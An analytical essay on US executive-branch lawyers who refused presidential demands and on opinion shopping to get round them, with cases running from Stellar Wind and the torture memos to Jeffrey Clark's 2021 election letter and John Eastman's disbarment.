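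Wheeler thinks admirers of Goldsmith, whom she calls the "hospital hero", have overlooked how much he approved. In emptywheel's *Executive Still Hiding Its Phone Dragnet Self Authorization* (2014), she read his memorandum as allowing bulk collection of phone metadata, but not internet metadata, on the president's authority alone. She soon decided, in emptywheel's *Hospital Hero Jack Goldsmith, the Destroyer of the Internet Dragnet*, that it covered internet metadata too. She is right that Goldsmith discussed email metadata and found that the Fourth Amendment did not protect it. But the sections that would settle how much he allowed under FISA are still redacted, and the bulk internet collection remained suspended until a court approved it.

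That happened on 14 July 2004. The Justice Department had asked the surveillance court for an order under the FISA provision on devices that record where communications come from and go to, but not their contents. Such orders ordinarily covered particular phone lines or accounts, but officials now proposed one for internet traffic in bulk. They promised that only ten analysts would have access to the data, that a senior official would approve each search, and that analysts would search only for addresses they reasonably suspected of having a terrorist link. They expected to send about 400 tips a year to the FBI and the CIA, a quarter of which would include information on Americans.

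Kollar-Kotelly, the judge Yoo had written to in 2002, approved the plan. She added a rule that analysts could not base their suspicion solely on speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects, and she required the NSA to keep a log of searches. The government had to return for a new order about every 90 days. Several officials told the inspectors general that they had obtained all the authority they wanted. The NSA soon collected data outside the terms of the order, and the court found that the agency had "violated its own proposed limitations", but Kollar-Kotelly allowed the collection to continue.

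The refusal interrupted bulk collection of internet metadata for about three and a half months. When collection resumed, a judge had authorised it and could demand explanations, which no judge could do before. Whether that justified the fight depends on how much one trusts a secret court that hears only the government's side. Court approval was an improvement on an order that rested on one lawyer's unreviewed opinion, but a much smaller one than the popular story implies.

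Goldsmith never claimed to have opposed the programme as a whole. In his memoir, *The Terror Presidency* (2007), he describes himself as a conservative who shared the administration's aims and thought it could have got most of what it wanted by asking Congress. He also recalls Addington remarking, a few weeks before the hospital visit, that they were "one bomb away" from getting rid of the surveillance court. The metadata collection was still classified when the book appeared, so he could not tell readers what he had objected to.

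The same secrecy had helped Gonzales. After The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005, Bush confirmed only the interception of content. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Another controversy for Alberto Gonzales*, Gonzales, by then attorney general, told senators in February 2006 that there had been no "serious disagreement" about the programme the president had confirmed. His wording left out the collection of metadata. It was misleading even about content, because Bush had also changed the rules for intercepting content on 19 March 2004.

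The newspaper's disclosure did more than the resignation threats to bring the rest of the programme under the court's supervision. The Justice Department obtained an order for bulk telephone metadata in May 2006 and one for content in January 2007. A second judge then refused to renew the content order on the government's broad terms, ruling that only the court could decide whom the NSA had probable cause to target. Congress responded with laws, beginning in August 2007, that gave the NSA wider surveillance powers than Bush had claimed under Stellar Wind.

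## Finding another lawyer who will say yes

In March 2004, the Justice Department would not certify President Bush's surveillance programme, and by the next day he had another lawyer's signature. This was opinion shopping, which means seeking a second legal opinion, or a new lawyer, because the first said no. It is usually the easiest way round a refusal, since officials do not have to persuade the lawyer who refused.

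Leaders have several ways to get the legal approval they want. Bush turned to a friendlier office, that of his own counsel. In October 1973, Nixon kept replacing the adviser until he reached Bork. Jack Straw overruled Michael Wood over Iraq, although the attorney general had the final say. David Addington refused to show Yoo's surveillance opinions to the NSA's general counsel, which kept possible objectors uninformed. A leader can also narrow the question. In 2017 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) approved Trump's first travel ban after reviewing only the order's text, not its context, according to *Rubber Stamp or Rule of Law?*, an essay by the Washington watchdog group POGO. OLC also rarely checks the facts it receives, so whoever frames the question has a good deal of control over the answer.

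Seeking a second legal opinion is often sensible, because the first lawyer may be wrong or too timid. In an honest second opinion, the second lawyer gets the same question, the same facts and the first lawyer's reasons, and the client is prepared to hear no again. Outsiders can't see whether the client was prepared for that, but they can sometimes find out what each lawyer was shown and whether the client stopped asking after the first yes.

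### The interrogation opinion of August 2002

In March 2002 the CIA captured Abu Zubaydah, who it believed was a senior al-Qaeda leader. It wanted to use harsh methods on him, including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. American law makes it a crime for officials abroad to deliberately inflict severe physical or mental pain on a prisoner. That July the agency's lawyers asked Michael Chertoff, the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, to promise in advance not to prosecute, and he refused.

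The CIA got its assurance from OLC instead. On 1 August Jay Bybee, the head of the office, signed an opinion that John Yoo had written with a junior colleague. They concluded that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure or death, a standard they took from statutes on emergency medical benefits. They also argued that the torture law could not constitutionally restrict interrogations that the president ordered in wartime, and that interrogators might plead necessity or self-defence. A second opinion, which stayed classified for years, approved ten techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah.

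The department's ethics office, the Office of Professional Responsibility, later found that Yoo had added the sections on presidential power and on defences in mid-July, after Chertoff's refusal and a meeting with White House lawyers. When Patrick Philbin, the reviewing deputy, advised him to remove the section on presidential power, Yoo told him, "They want it in there."

Yoo consulted the CIA, the White House counsel's office, Addington and the Criminal Division, but not the State Department, whose lawyers knew the most about the international treaty against torture. Jack Goldsmith wrote in his memoir that the White House's ostensible reason was fear of leaks, but that excluding the State Department also helped it control the outcome. Military lawyers joined the discussion only in early 2003, when the Pentagon drew up its own interrogation rules based on a similar opinion by Yoo. Several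 objected in writing, but the Pentagon finished its report that April without telling them. Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel, who had led the objections, learned of the final version more than a year later.

Yoo has defended the opinion by saying that the government expected another attack, the statute was vague, and the CIA needed to know exactly what was legal. He thought a lawyer should describe what the law permits and leave the policy choice to others. That is a fair account of the job, but Yoo did not do it well. His opinion never mentioned *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Any lawyer would expect an argument about wartime power to discuss that case, and a State Department lawyer would probably have pointed out the omission.

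The main opinion lasted less than two years. Newspapers obtained it in June 2004, and Goldsmith, by then the head of OLC, withdrew it that month and resigned. The CIA suspended its techniques while it waited for new approval. In December his successor, Daniel Levin, issued a replacement that dropped the organ-failure standard but said in a footnote that the office's earlier conclusions about particular treatment would not change. Steven Bradbury, the next head of the office, approved the techniques again in May 2005, by which time the CIA had lost several months and much of its reputation.

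Yoo and Bybee, who wrote the memos, lost less. In July 2009 the ethics office concluded that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct and that Bybee had recklessly disregarded his duties. David Margolis, a senior career official, overruled the office in January 2010. He found that the two men had shown poor judgment but had not committed misconduct, because the investigators had not applied a clear standard that the men should have known at the time. He also believed that Yoo sincerely held his extreme view of presidential power. That is probably true, and it shows that a client who already knows what a lawyer believes can shop for an opinion with little pressure. The department did not refer either man to the bodies that license lawyers. Bybee had been a federal appeals judge since 2003, a promotion that POGO cites in arguing for tougher ethical standards at OLC.

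### Libya, 2011

In 2011 President Obama received conflicting legal advice on whether American forces could stay in the air campaign in Libya without authorisation from Congress, and he followed the lawyers who said they could. American forces had joined the campaign against the Libyan government on 19 March to protect civilians. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into "hostilities" must withdraw them 60 days after reporting to Congress unless Congress authorises the operation. For Libya, the 60 days ended on 20 May. NATO had taken command by then, but American drones were still firing missiles.

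Caroline Krass, the acting head of OLC, and Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, thought this still counted as hostilities, so Obama would have to stop or scale back the operation. Eric Holder, the attorney general, reportedly agreed with Krass. Robert Bauer, the White House counsel, and Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, thought it did not. Obama accepted their view. The White House published its argument on 15 June, almost four weeks after the deadline, and two days later *The New York Times* revealed whose advice he had rejected.

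Koh defended the decision before a Senate committee, saying that Congress had never defined "hostilities" and that government lawyers had read the word flexibly since the 1970s. He argued that the mission was limited, that American forces had suffered no casualties and were not fighting on the ground, that escalation was unlikely, and that other countries were flying most of the sorties. The problem with this reading is that it lets a president bomb a country indefinitely if that country is too weak to shoot back. The White House said that disagreement over how an old statute applied to a new kind of conflict was normal and healthy.

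Obama had the power to do this. The president must see that the laws are faithfully executed, so his interpretations of them bind the executive branch, as Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* explains. Presidents usually leave legal interpretation to the attorney general and OLC, but they may take advice from whomever they like. Earlier presidents had very rarely overruled either.

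Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, thought Obama had set a worse legal precedent than the torture opinions had, although he considered torture much worse morally. He wrote in *The New York Times* that Yoo's work had mocked the law but OLC had at least approved it, whereas Obama had ignored the office and relied on his own counsel. A year earlier, in *The Decline and Fall of the American Republic* (2010), Ackerman had argued that OLC was too political to restrain presidents and proposed replacing it with a tribunal of executive-branch judges.

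Trevor Morrison, a law professor who had worked at OLC and in Obama's White House, had criticised Ackerman's book for underrating OLC's habits of independence. In a response on Libya in the *Harvard Law Review Forum*, he accepted that a president may reject the office's advice, but he worried about the reported procedure. The White House had apparently not asked OLC for a formal opinion, and had instead collected the views of several departments' lawyers and treated OLC's as one among them. Morrison thought this would damage the office if it became normal, but that a single episode did not prove Ackerman's larger case.

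Morrison seems closer to the truth, since Krass's answer is hard to reconcile with the claim that OLC always tells presidents yes. But she was easier to ignore because she gave no formal written refusal, which Obama would have had to overrule openly. Obama faced only modest consequences. The House of Representatives refused to authorise the operation but also refused to cut off its funding, a judge dismissed a lawsuit by ten House members for lack of standing, and the campaign went on until October.

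### Executive Order 14215, 2025

Trump's second administration set out to have fewer arguments with its own lawyers. Russell Vought, its budget director, had complained in 2023 that lawyers in the first term would "come in and say it's not legal". His general counsel, Mark Paoletta, said that too many of them had tried to thwart the president, and that their successors should be "as aggressive as possible" in helping him. In February 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, fired the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, saying he wanted sound constitutional advice from people who did not set out to be "roadblocks". These officials had a point about over-cautious lawyers, but Vought also said he didn't want the president to lose a moment to fights about whether something was legal, and a lawyer who honestly thinks a plan is unlawful has to object to it.

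Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed on 18 February 2025, bars employees from contradicting his or the attorney general's legal views. It makes those views "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties", even at agencies that Congress designed to be independent. The newsletter Executive Functions accepts that presidents have long had the final say on legal questions within the executive branch. George Washington interpreted the law for his government when he proclaimed neutrality in 1793, but he first heard conflicting views from three members of his cabinet. The newsletter objects that Trump exercises the final say without the debate that used to come before it.

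As evidence, the newsletter reports hearing from several people that OLC had lost much of its role in vetting orders. Trump's order on birthright citizenship contradicted an earlier OLC opinion. The White House said that its counsel, David Warrington, had approved a government-wide spending freeze, which the budget office soon withdrew. OLC would normally have reviewed the freeze first, and the newsletter thinks it would have disapproved. Much of this is inference by outsiders. T. Elliot Gaiser, a former solicitor general of Ohio, took charge of OLC later that year, and the office has since supplied opinions on several of the president's most contested policies. In August 2026 it advised that soldiers may arrest migrants just outside military zones on the Mexican border, according to CBS News' *Justice Department expands military's power to detain migrants accused of trespassing*. The White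 House has less need to avoid OLC now that the office usually gives it the answer it wants.

### The boat-strike opinion

The opinion approving the strikes on suspected drug boats came after the first strike. Trump authorised force against the smuggling groups on 25 July 2025, Hegseth ordered the strikes on 5 August, and the attacks began on 2 September. OLC issued its opinion on 5 September, according to the chronology in federal judge Paul Engelmayer's (2026) *Opinion & Order*. Press reports had placed it earlier that summer, and OLC may well have given informal advice before it finished the text. Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama*, citing a complaint against Gaiser, reports that he signed the 49-page opinion. Members of Congress who have read it say it rests on the claim that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug smugglers, which would bring the killings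 under the laws of war.

Some military lawyers reportedly disagreed. NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior lawyer at Southern Command, which runs the operation, had warned that August that the strikes could amount to extrajudicial killings and expose service members to prosecution, and that more senior officials, including OLC's lawyers, had overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any lawyer who knew about the operations had raised such concerns. If the report is right, overruling him was an ordinary use of OLC's authority to settle legal disputes. It would count as shopping only if someone had decided the answer beforehand, and nobody outside government can judge that without the text.

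Keeping the opinion secret has proved difficult because so many people rely on it. On 30 September 2026 Engelmayer ruled that the Pentagon had adopted it as "working law", which defeated two of the government's three claims of privilege. The third privilege protects confidential advice to the president, but the government can lose it by showing the advice to people outside his circle of advisers for purposes other than advising him. The judge ordered the government to give him a list, which only he would see, of everyone who had seen the opinion. The government argued that circulation within the executive branch could never end the privilege, and that even giving him the list would violate the separation of powers. He called both arguments baseless on 27 October. He was still considering the third claim in early December, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated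 Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*.

An opinion can reassure officers only if they, or someone they trust, have read it, and each new reader weakens the case for keeping it secret. Meanwhile the strikes continued, and the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026), a statement by one of the groups suing for the opinion's release, put the death toll at 234 by the end of September.

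### The Presidential Records Act opinion

OLC published its opinion on presidential papers, so anyone can check the reasoning. The opinion, dated 1 April 2026, rejected the entire Presidential Records Act and advised that the president "need not further comply" with it. Congress passed the act after Nixon tried to keep control of his tapes, and it makes White House records public property. The next day Warrington told staff that the act no longer bound them, as Macagnone reports in *Judge rules that Trump cannot ignore Presidential Records Act*.

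The administration argues that the act exceeds Congress's powers and intrudes on the president's, and that keeping so many records burdens the White House and discourages candid advice. Presidents did decide what happened to their papers for about 200 years. KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) reports that Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who served under Bush, defends the attack on the act as a response to an overbroad post-Watergate law. He also thinks Congress could probably pass a more thoughtful one, which is a much more modest position than declaring the whole act void.

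Jonathan Shaub, a law professor who once worked at OLC, called the opinion "embarrassing". In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a similar law covering Nixon's papers, as the Justice Department had urged, and the following year OLC told Congress that it could pass the 1978 act. *A New Low?* (Shaub, 2026) describes how OLC now dismissed the Supreme Court's ruling as "wrong". Its 52-page opinion never mentioned the Property Clause, which lets Congress make rules for federal property and which the department had relied on in 1977. The opinion also treated a duty to preserve papers as if it were a duty to disclose them, and so drew on decades of precedent about presidents refusing to give documents to Congress. Much of its case rested on a new principle, that a law which burdens executive power cannot be "necessary and proper" to carry it out. When the department's litigators repeated this in court,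 they cited only the OLC opinion as authority.

Shaub infers that OLC either rushed the work or shaped it to reach a result the White House wanted. He has no direct evidence of a request, but OLC is supposed to avoid abstract questions under its own guidelines, and he could find no pending dispute that required an answer.

On 20 May Judge John Bates, a George W. Bush appointee, ordered most White House staff to obey the act and not to rely on OLC's opinion. He found the act likely valid, partly under the Property Clause, which the government's litigators had had to address without help from OLC. The breadth of OLC's opinion also helped the plaintiffs, since a narrower one might have kept them out of court. According to Law & Crime's *Judge blocks trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act*, Bates found a substantial risk that the White House was no longer fully complying,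 based on the government's own declaration that it did not have to. The government said that it was still preserving the "lion's share" of records, but Warrington's replacement rules covered only emails and some text messages, according to Polantz and Sneed (2026), in *Judge halts White House’s rollback of presidential records-retention policies*.

The order does not bind Trump, the vice-president or the National Archives. Trump can therefore still treat his own papers as OLC advised, and the archivist can do the same with the records of past presidents. Shaub predicted in May that if Democrats won the House, the archivist would refuse their requests for papers from Trump's first term without having to give a legal reason. Democrats won the House in November. When the government's appeal was argued on 16 October, the judges pressed its lawyer to say where the president's power over his papers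 ended (Foretek, 2026, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*).

Gaiser's prospects now depend partly on these opinions. Trump has nominated him for a lifetime judgeship in Texas, and a legal group filed a bar complaint against him on 18 November over the boat strikes and the records act. Senators have used a nomination to get an OLC opinion before. Talking Points Memo's *Why This Trump Lame-Duck Judicial Nomination Could be a Self-Own* describes how, in 2014, the Obama administration gave senators its secret opinion on killing American citizens in Yemen with drones just before they voted on making the opinion's author, David Barron, a judge. The Republican senator John Cornyn has held up Gaiser's nomination in committee, but his stated objections are that Gaiser is not from Texas and has little trial experience.

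## The threat of mass resignation, January 2021

In the last weeks of his first term, President Donald Trump wanted the Justice Department to cast doubt on the 2020 election, which he had lost to Joe Biden, but the department's leaders refused. On 3 January 2021 he came close to putting Jeffrey Clark, a more willing official, in charge of the department. He backed down that night after hearing that much of its leadership would resign. If the plan had worked, a defeated president would have stayed in office, so this was a much plainer attempt at a power grab than anything the department's lawyers resisted in 2004.

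Much of the evidence comes from Senate Judiciary Committee interviews with three former officials in August 2021. The committee's Democratic majority published the transcripts that October with its staff report, *Subverting Justice*. The witnesses were not under oath, but lying to the investigators would have been a crime. One of them, Jeffrey Rosen, later repeated his account to the House January 6 committee and testified with two other department leaders at its public hearing in June 2022. Clark declined a voluntary interview with the Senate and invoked his right against self-incrimination in the House investigation. As with the surveillance dispute, the fullest accounts come from the officials who refused to go along.

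### What Trump wanted after Barr left

William Barr, the attorney general, had let prosecutors look into fraud claims before the states certified their results, contrary to the department's usual practice. On 1 December he told the Associated Press that they had found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the outcome. He announced his resignation on 14 December and left on the 23rd. His deputy, Rosen, became acting attorney general, and Richard Donoghue took over as Rosen's deputy.

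Trump called or met Rosen, Donoghue or both at least nine times between Barr's announcement and 3 January, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's Democrats. He wanted the department to say publicly that the election was suspect. On 27 December Rosen told him that the department could not simply change the result. According to Donoghue's handwritten notes, Trump replied that he only wanted them to "say that the election was corrupt" and leave the rest to him and Republican congressmen. Trump was already making the accusation daily, but he could not give it the department's authority.

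Trump was also interested in a lawsuit asking the Supreme Court to throw out the electoral votes of Pennsylvania, Georgia, Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Nevada. Kurt Olsen, a private lawyer, urged Rosen to file it. The court had already rejected a similar suit by Texas because Texas had no standing to challenge how other states ran their elections. Department lawyers thought the federal government had no better claim, since it has no legal stake in which candidate wins. On 30 December Rosen told Trump that the department could not file the suit. Rosen testified that Trump did not resist or try to overrule him.

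### Clark's letter to Georgia

Clark was the department's chief environmental lawyer and, since September, the acting head of its Civil Division. Neither job involved investigating election crimes. Scott Perry, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, introduced him to Trump, and in late December Clark met with the president without telling Rosen. The department's rules limited such contacts to keep the White House from steering particular cases.

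On 28 December Clark emailed Rosen and Donoghue a draft letter to Georgia's governor and the leaders of its legislature. In it he claimed that the department had "identified significant concerns" that might have affected the outcome in several states, including Georgia. He recommended that the governor call a special session of the legislature to review the evidence and decide whether to appoint different electors, the people who formally cast a state's votes for president. If the governor refused, Clark argued, the legislature had an implied power under the US Constitution to call itself into session. He also pointed out that Trump supporters had met in December and cast votes as Georgia's electors, so legislators would have had a rival slate ready to adopt.

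*Inside ex-DOJ environment chief's Trump election maneuvering* (King, 2021) reported that Clark wanted to send the same message to lawmakers in other swing states after Georgia, and to announce an investigation publicly.

The draft letter had spaces for the signatures of Rosen, Donoghue and Clark. Clark could have signed alone, but state legislators had already heard many lawyers' opinions, and a letter from only the acting head of the Civil Division would have looked like another. He needed Rosen and Donoghue to sign because they could speak for the whole department.

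Donoghue answered within a couple of hours that there was "no chance" he would sign it "or anything remotely like this". He objected that its factual claim was false, because the department's open investigations involved too few votes to matter and he knew of nothing that raised significant concerns about the result in any state. He also thought it was not the department's role to tell a state how to choose its electors. Rosen agreed with him, and the three men argued about it in person that evening.

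Clark kept pressing for the letter. He told Rosen that Trump was considering him for acting attorney general, and offered to turn the president down if Rosen signed. Rosen still refused. The final meeting took place six days after the draft and three days before Congress was due to count the electoral votes.

### Sunday 3 January

On Sunday afternoon Clark told Rosen privately that Trump was going to replace him with Clark that day, and suggested that he stay on as Clark's deputy. According to PBS's *Former top DOJ official Richard Donoghue speaks on Jeffrey Clark's push*, Rosen replied that there was "no universe" in which that would happen. He said he would not let a subordinate fire him, and asked the White House for a meeting. White House phone logs from that afternoon, which the House committee later obtained, already listed Clark as acting attorney general.

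Meanwhile, Donoghue and Rosen's chief of staff held a conference call with most of the assistant attorneys general, who run the department's divisions. Donoghue told them what was happening and asked what they would do. He testified that he had first asked John Demers, the head of the National Security Division, to stay whatever happened, because a gap there would put the country at risk. Everyone on the call said they would resign.

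Clark was also hearing warnings from the White House. Federal prosecutors later alleged that a deputy White House counsel told an unnamed conspirator, whom news organisations identified as Clark, that there would be riots in every major city if Trump stayed in office. The conspirator allegedly replied that this was the purpose of the Insurrection Act, which lets presidents use troops at home. The deputy counsel was Patrick Philbin, who had helped stop the bulk collection of internet metadata in 2004.

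The Oval Office meeting began early that evening and lasted well over two hours. Trump opened it by saying that Rosen was not "going to do anything to overturn the election", according to PBS's *Senate report details Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 presidential election*. He had Rosen and Clark argue for the job in front of him. Donoghue, OLC head Steven Engel, White House counsel Pat Cipollone, Philbin and another White House lawyer all sided with Rosen.

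Trump asked what he had to lose. Donoghue later testified, in a hearing excerpted by Democracy Now!, that he had warned Trump he could have "hundreds and hundreds of resignations" within three days and had asked how that would reflect on him. Cipollone called the letter a "murder-suicide pact". Clark also suggested that OLC advise Vice-President Mike Pence on his powers in presiding over the count, but Engel replied that OLC does not advise the Senate's presiding officer.

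Engel made perhaps the most effective argument. He told Trump that nobody would pay attention to the letter, only to the fact that the president had gone through two attorneys general in two weeks until he found "the environmental guy" to sign it. He said Clark would be "leading a graveyard". Trump needed the department's reputation, and getting the signature this way would have destroyed much of it.

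Trump decided to keep Rosen. By Donoghue's account, Trump told Clark that the others would quit and that Clark would get nothing done in the time left. Clark tried to change Trump's mind but failed.

New Hampshire Public Radio's *Former DOJ officials detail threatening to resign en masse* (2022) fairly describes officials banding together to block Clark. But the figure of "hundreds" of resignations was Donoghue's estimate, and he had asked only a handful of people. Nearly all of those he asked were political appointees who would lose their jobs on 20 January anyway, so they were giving up little more than two weeks' work. Comey and Mueller had risked far more in 2004. The threat still worked because Trump also had only those two weeks, too little time to rebuild the department's leadership and use it.

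### The removal of Byung Jin Pak

Trump did get rid of one federal prosecutor that night, Byung Jin "BJay" Pak, the US attorney in Atlanta. At Barr's request, Pak's office had looked into a video that Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani said showed election workers pulling out a suitcase of illegal ballots. Investigators found that the suitcase was an ordinary ballot container. The day before the Oval Office meeting, Trump had phoned Georgia's secretary of state, demanded that he "find" enough votes to win, and complained about a "never-Trumper" US attorney.

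At the meeting Trump wanted to fire Pak. His advisers persuaded him to accept a resignation instead, and Donoghue phoned Pak late that evening to tell him. Pak had planned to stay until the inauguration, but he left the next day, citing "unforeseen circumstances", according to GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster. Within a week The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had forced him out.

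Trump skipped Pak's first assistant, who would normally have taken over, and chose Bobby Christine, the US attorney in Savannah. The Senate Democrats concluded that Trump expected Christine to "do something" about fraud. Christine brought in extra staff to work on election cases, but within days he reached the same conclusion as Pak. He told his new office that there was nothing to the main claims, according to a recording obtained by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

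### The Senate's two accounts

The Senate Judiciary Committee's Democrats and Republicans published separate reports on 7 October 2021. Both reports draw on the same three interviews and mostly agree about who did what. Dick Durbin, the Democratic chairman, said the country had come within "a half-step" of a full-blown constitutional crisis, and credited "a number of upstanding Americans" in the department with preventing it.

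The Republican staff replied in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *In Their Own Words* (2021) that Trump had listened to his advisers and followed their recommendations. They noted that he twice rejected Clark's letter, twice declined to fire Rosen, and did not file the lawsuit. Clark had told Rosen that the plan consisted of "my ideas", meaning they were not Trump's. Donoghue testified that the president's complaints had "no impact" on the department's investigations. He also testified that Pak's employees and the Election Crimes Branch had been "dragging their feet", so some of Trump's impatience had a basis. Rosen agreed that Trump's decisions were within his authority. Charles Grassley, the committee's senior Republican, also objected in its *Grassley Releases Republican Report on Review of Trump's Management of Justice Department* that the Democrats had published their report before receiving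 all the documents or hearing from Clark.

Grassley was right that the record was thin. The House committee later filled many of the gaps with testimony from Engel and the White House lawyers, which supported the Democrats' account of 3 January.

The Republicans have a point that a president may hear bad advice and reject it. But by their own account, Trump rejected the letter twice in the same meeting, the second time when Clark tried to reopen the decision. Trump had repeatedly heard advice against the letter's central claim since early December, and on 3 January he was still ready to promote Clark, who wanted to send it. The prospect of resignations seems to be what had changed by that evening.

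The staff also wrote that Trump told Rosen he did not expect the department to overturn the election. This probably refers to the call of 27 December, in which Trump went on to ask the department to call the election corrupt. Donoghue said that the pressure had no impact, but his statement is better evidence of his own conduct than of Trump's.

### What the letter could have achieved

By 3 January the letter had little chance of changing the result by legal means. Georgia's electors had voted on 14 December, the day set by federal law. Governor Brian Kemp, a Republican, had already refused to call a special session to replace them, and the legislature's regular session would not open until 11 January, five days after Congress's count. Even if Georgia had withdrawn its 16 votes, Biden would still have led by 290 to 232. Trump would have needed at least two more states to reach a tie, which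 the House of Representatives would have broken, with each state's delegation casting one vote.

Congress was another barrier. Under the law then in force, one senator and one representative could together object to a state's votes, but Congress would discard the votes only if both chambers agreed, and Democrats controlled the House. On 6 January, after a mob had stormed the Capitol, the Senate rejected the objection to Arizona's votes 93 to 6. A Georgia congressman tried to object to his own state's votes but could not find a senator to join him.

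The more realistic danger was that Clark's letter would have added to the pressure on Pence. John Eastman, a lawyer advising Trump, wanted Pence to reject the disputed votes or suspend the count so that state legislatures could reconsider. This plan was weak partly because no legislature had asked for more time. If the Justice Department had told several legislatures that it had significant concerns and that they should meet, Eastman could have presented the disputes as real. Wavering legislators and senators could have cited the letter. It would also have reached the people who came to Washington on 6 January believing that the election was stolen.

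Donoghue told the House committee that sending the letter might well have "spiraled us into a constitutional crisis". That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the threat of resignation saved the election. Pence resisted Trump's pressure without help from the Justice Department, and so did the officials who ran Georgia's election. Trump would have had to overcome several of these people as well as Rosen. The department's refusal probably prevented days of official confusion over who had won and spared Pence a much harder decision, and it may have prevented more violence.

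### *Trump v. United States*

In August 2023 a special counsel, Jack Smith, charged Trump with conspiring to overturn the election. Smith alleged, among other things, that Trump had tried to use the Justice Department to open sham investigations and send Clark's letter, and had threatened to replace Rosen when Rosen refused. Trump argued that he could not be prosecuted for official acts.

The Supreme Court largely agreed on 1 July 2024, by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution when they use powers that the Constitution gives to them alone, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and none for unofficial ones. He put Trump's dealings with the department in the first category, reasoning that the president has exclusive authority over federal investigations and prosecutions and must be able to remove an attorney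 general freely. The allegation that the proposed investigations were shams did not change this, because courts may not examine a president's motives for using such a power. The court sent most of the other allegations, including those about Pence and the rival electors, back to the trial judge.

Roberts worried that, without immunity, each president would govern in fear of prosecution by the next. The dissenters thought he had confused having a power with being free to abuse it. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that a president's power to remove an attorney general does not settle whether he may do it by poisoning him.

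The majority also barred prosecutors from using a president's immune acts to help prove other crimes, a point on which Justice Amy Coney Barrett disagreed. Smith therefore could not have called Rosen and Donoghue to testify about the Oval Office meeting, even to show that Trump knew his claims were false. In August 2024 he filed a new indictment without the Justice Department allegations. The case ended that November after Trump won the presidential election, because the department follows OLC's advice against prosecuting a sitting president.

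The ruling would probably have changed little on 3 January 2021, since the officials mostly warned Trump about resignations and embarrassment, not prison. It matters more for future disputes, because a president who orders the department to make a false claim about an election, and fires everyone who refuses, no longer needs to fear a criminal charge for it. Congress can still impeach him, and judges can still block what the department does.

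Subordinates did not gain this immunity, so they still have a personal reason to refuse. Clark faced criminal charges in Georgia until a prosecutor dropped them in 2025. He also faced a disciplinary case over the letter, and Clark (2026) told senators that he had defeated an early subpoena in that case. But presidents can pardon subordinates for federal crimes, and Trump pardoned Clark in November 2025.

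## Bar discipline after the 2020 election

Trump's November 2025 pardon shielded Jeffrey Clark from federal prosecution over the 2020 election, but it could not protect his District of Columbia law licence. The District's disciplinary board had recommended in July that he lose it. Lisa Graves, a co-founder of the campaign group Court Accountability Action, argues in All Rise News' *Saturday Rewind* that the Justice Department has since sued to protect him because a president can pardon its lawyers but cannot restore their right to practise.

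### How a disciplinary case works

Bar discipline is punishment of a lawyer by the body that licenses lawyers. It ranges from a reprimand to disbarment, which ends the right to practise. In the United States, each state and the District of Columbia licenses its own lawyers. Federal government lawyers also need one of these licences, and a 1998 law, the McDade-Murtha Amendment, requires them to follow state ethics rules as other lawyers do.

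A lawyer fired for refusing a president's order can still go into private practice, but one who obeys and then loses their licence may be unable to practise law at all. Courts elsewhere also tend to bar a lawyer who has been disbarred in one place. In August 2026, Colorado's federal trial court refused to let John Eastman practise there because California had disbarred him (Colorado Politics, *Colorado's federal court confirms John Eastman cannot practice due to disbarment*, 2026).

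Many federal lawyers hold a D.C. licence, so D.C.'s procedure matters most to them. Anyone can complain to the Office of Disciplinary Counsel, which investigates and may file charges. It must prove them by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits. A hearing committee hears the evidence and recommends a sanction. The Board on Professional Responsibility reviews that recommendation and makes its own to the D.C. Court of Appeals, the District's highest court, which makes the final decision. The court appoints the board and the board appoints the committees, so the president has no say in who serves on them. The president nominates the court's judges, but must choose from a commission's shortlist, and the judges serve 15-year terms.

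### John Eastman

Eastman, who wanted Vice-President Pence to reject disputed electoral votes, was Trump's private lawyer, not a government official. In January 2023 the State Bar of California brought 11 charges against him over his legal advice, his court filings and what he told Pence, Pence's counsel and the public. After a 34-day trial the State Bar Court found him culpable on ten of them and recommended disbarment, according to EconoTimes' *Supreme Court Seeks Response to John Eastman's Disbarment Petition* (2026). The court found, among other things, that he had been dishonest and had failed to support the Constitution. In June 2025 its appeal panel, the Review Department, agreed on ten charges and dismissed the claim that Eastman's speech at the rally on 6 January had contributed to the attack on the Capitol.

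The California Supreme Court disbarred John Eastman on 15 April 2026 by declining to review his case, without an opinion or a recorded dissent. Declining review usually implies nothing about who was right, but in disciplinary cases it counts as a final judgment on the merits, as At the Lectern's *California Supreme Court disbars President Trump's lawyer, John Eastman* (2026) explains. The court also ordered Eastman to pay $5,000 and the State Bar's costs.

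In September, Eastman asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. His lawyers set out their argument in Townhall's *ACLJ Defends Professor and Former Trump Lawyer John Eastman From Politicized Disbarment* (2026). They say the Review Department accepted that his statements were political speech, which a state may punish only for a compelling reason and under a narrowly drawn rule. They say it then asked only whether he had behaved as a reasonable lawyer would, and judged his statements together instead of one by one. Eastman also argues that only the federal courts that received his filings could start discipline over false statements in them.

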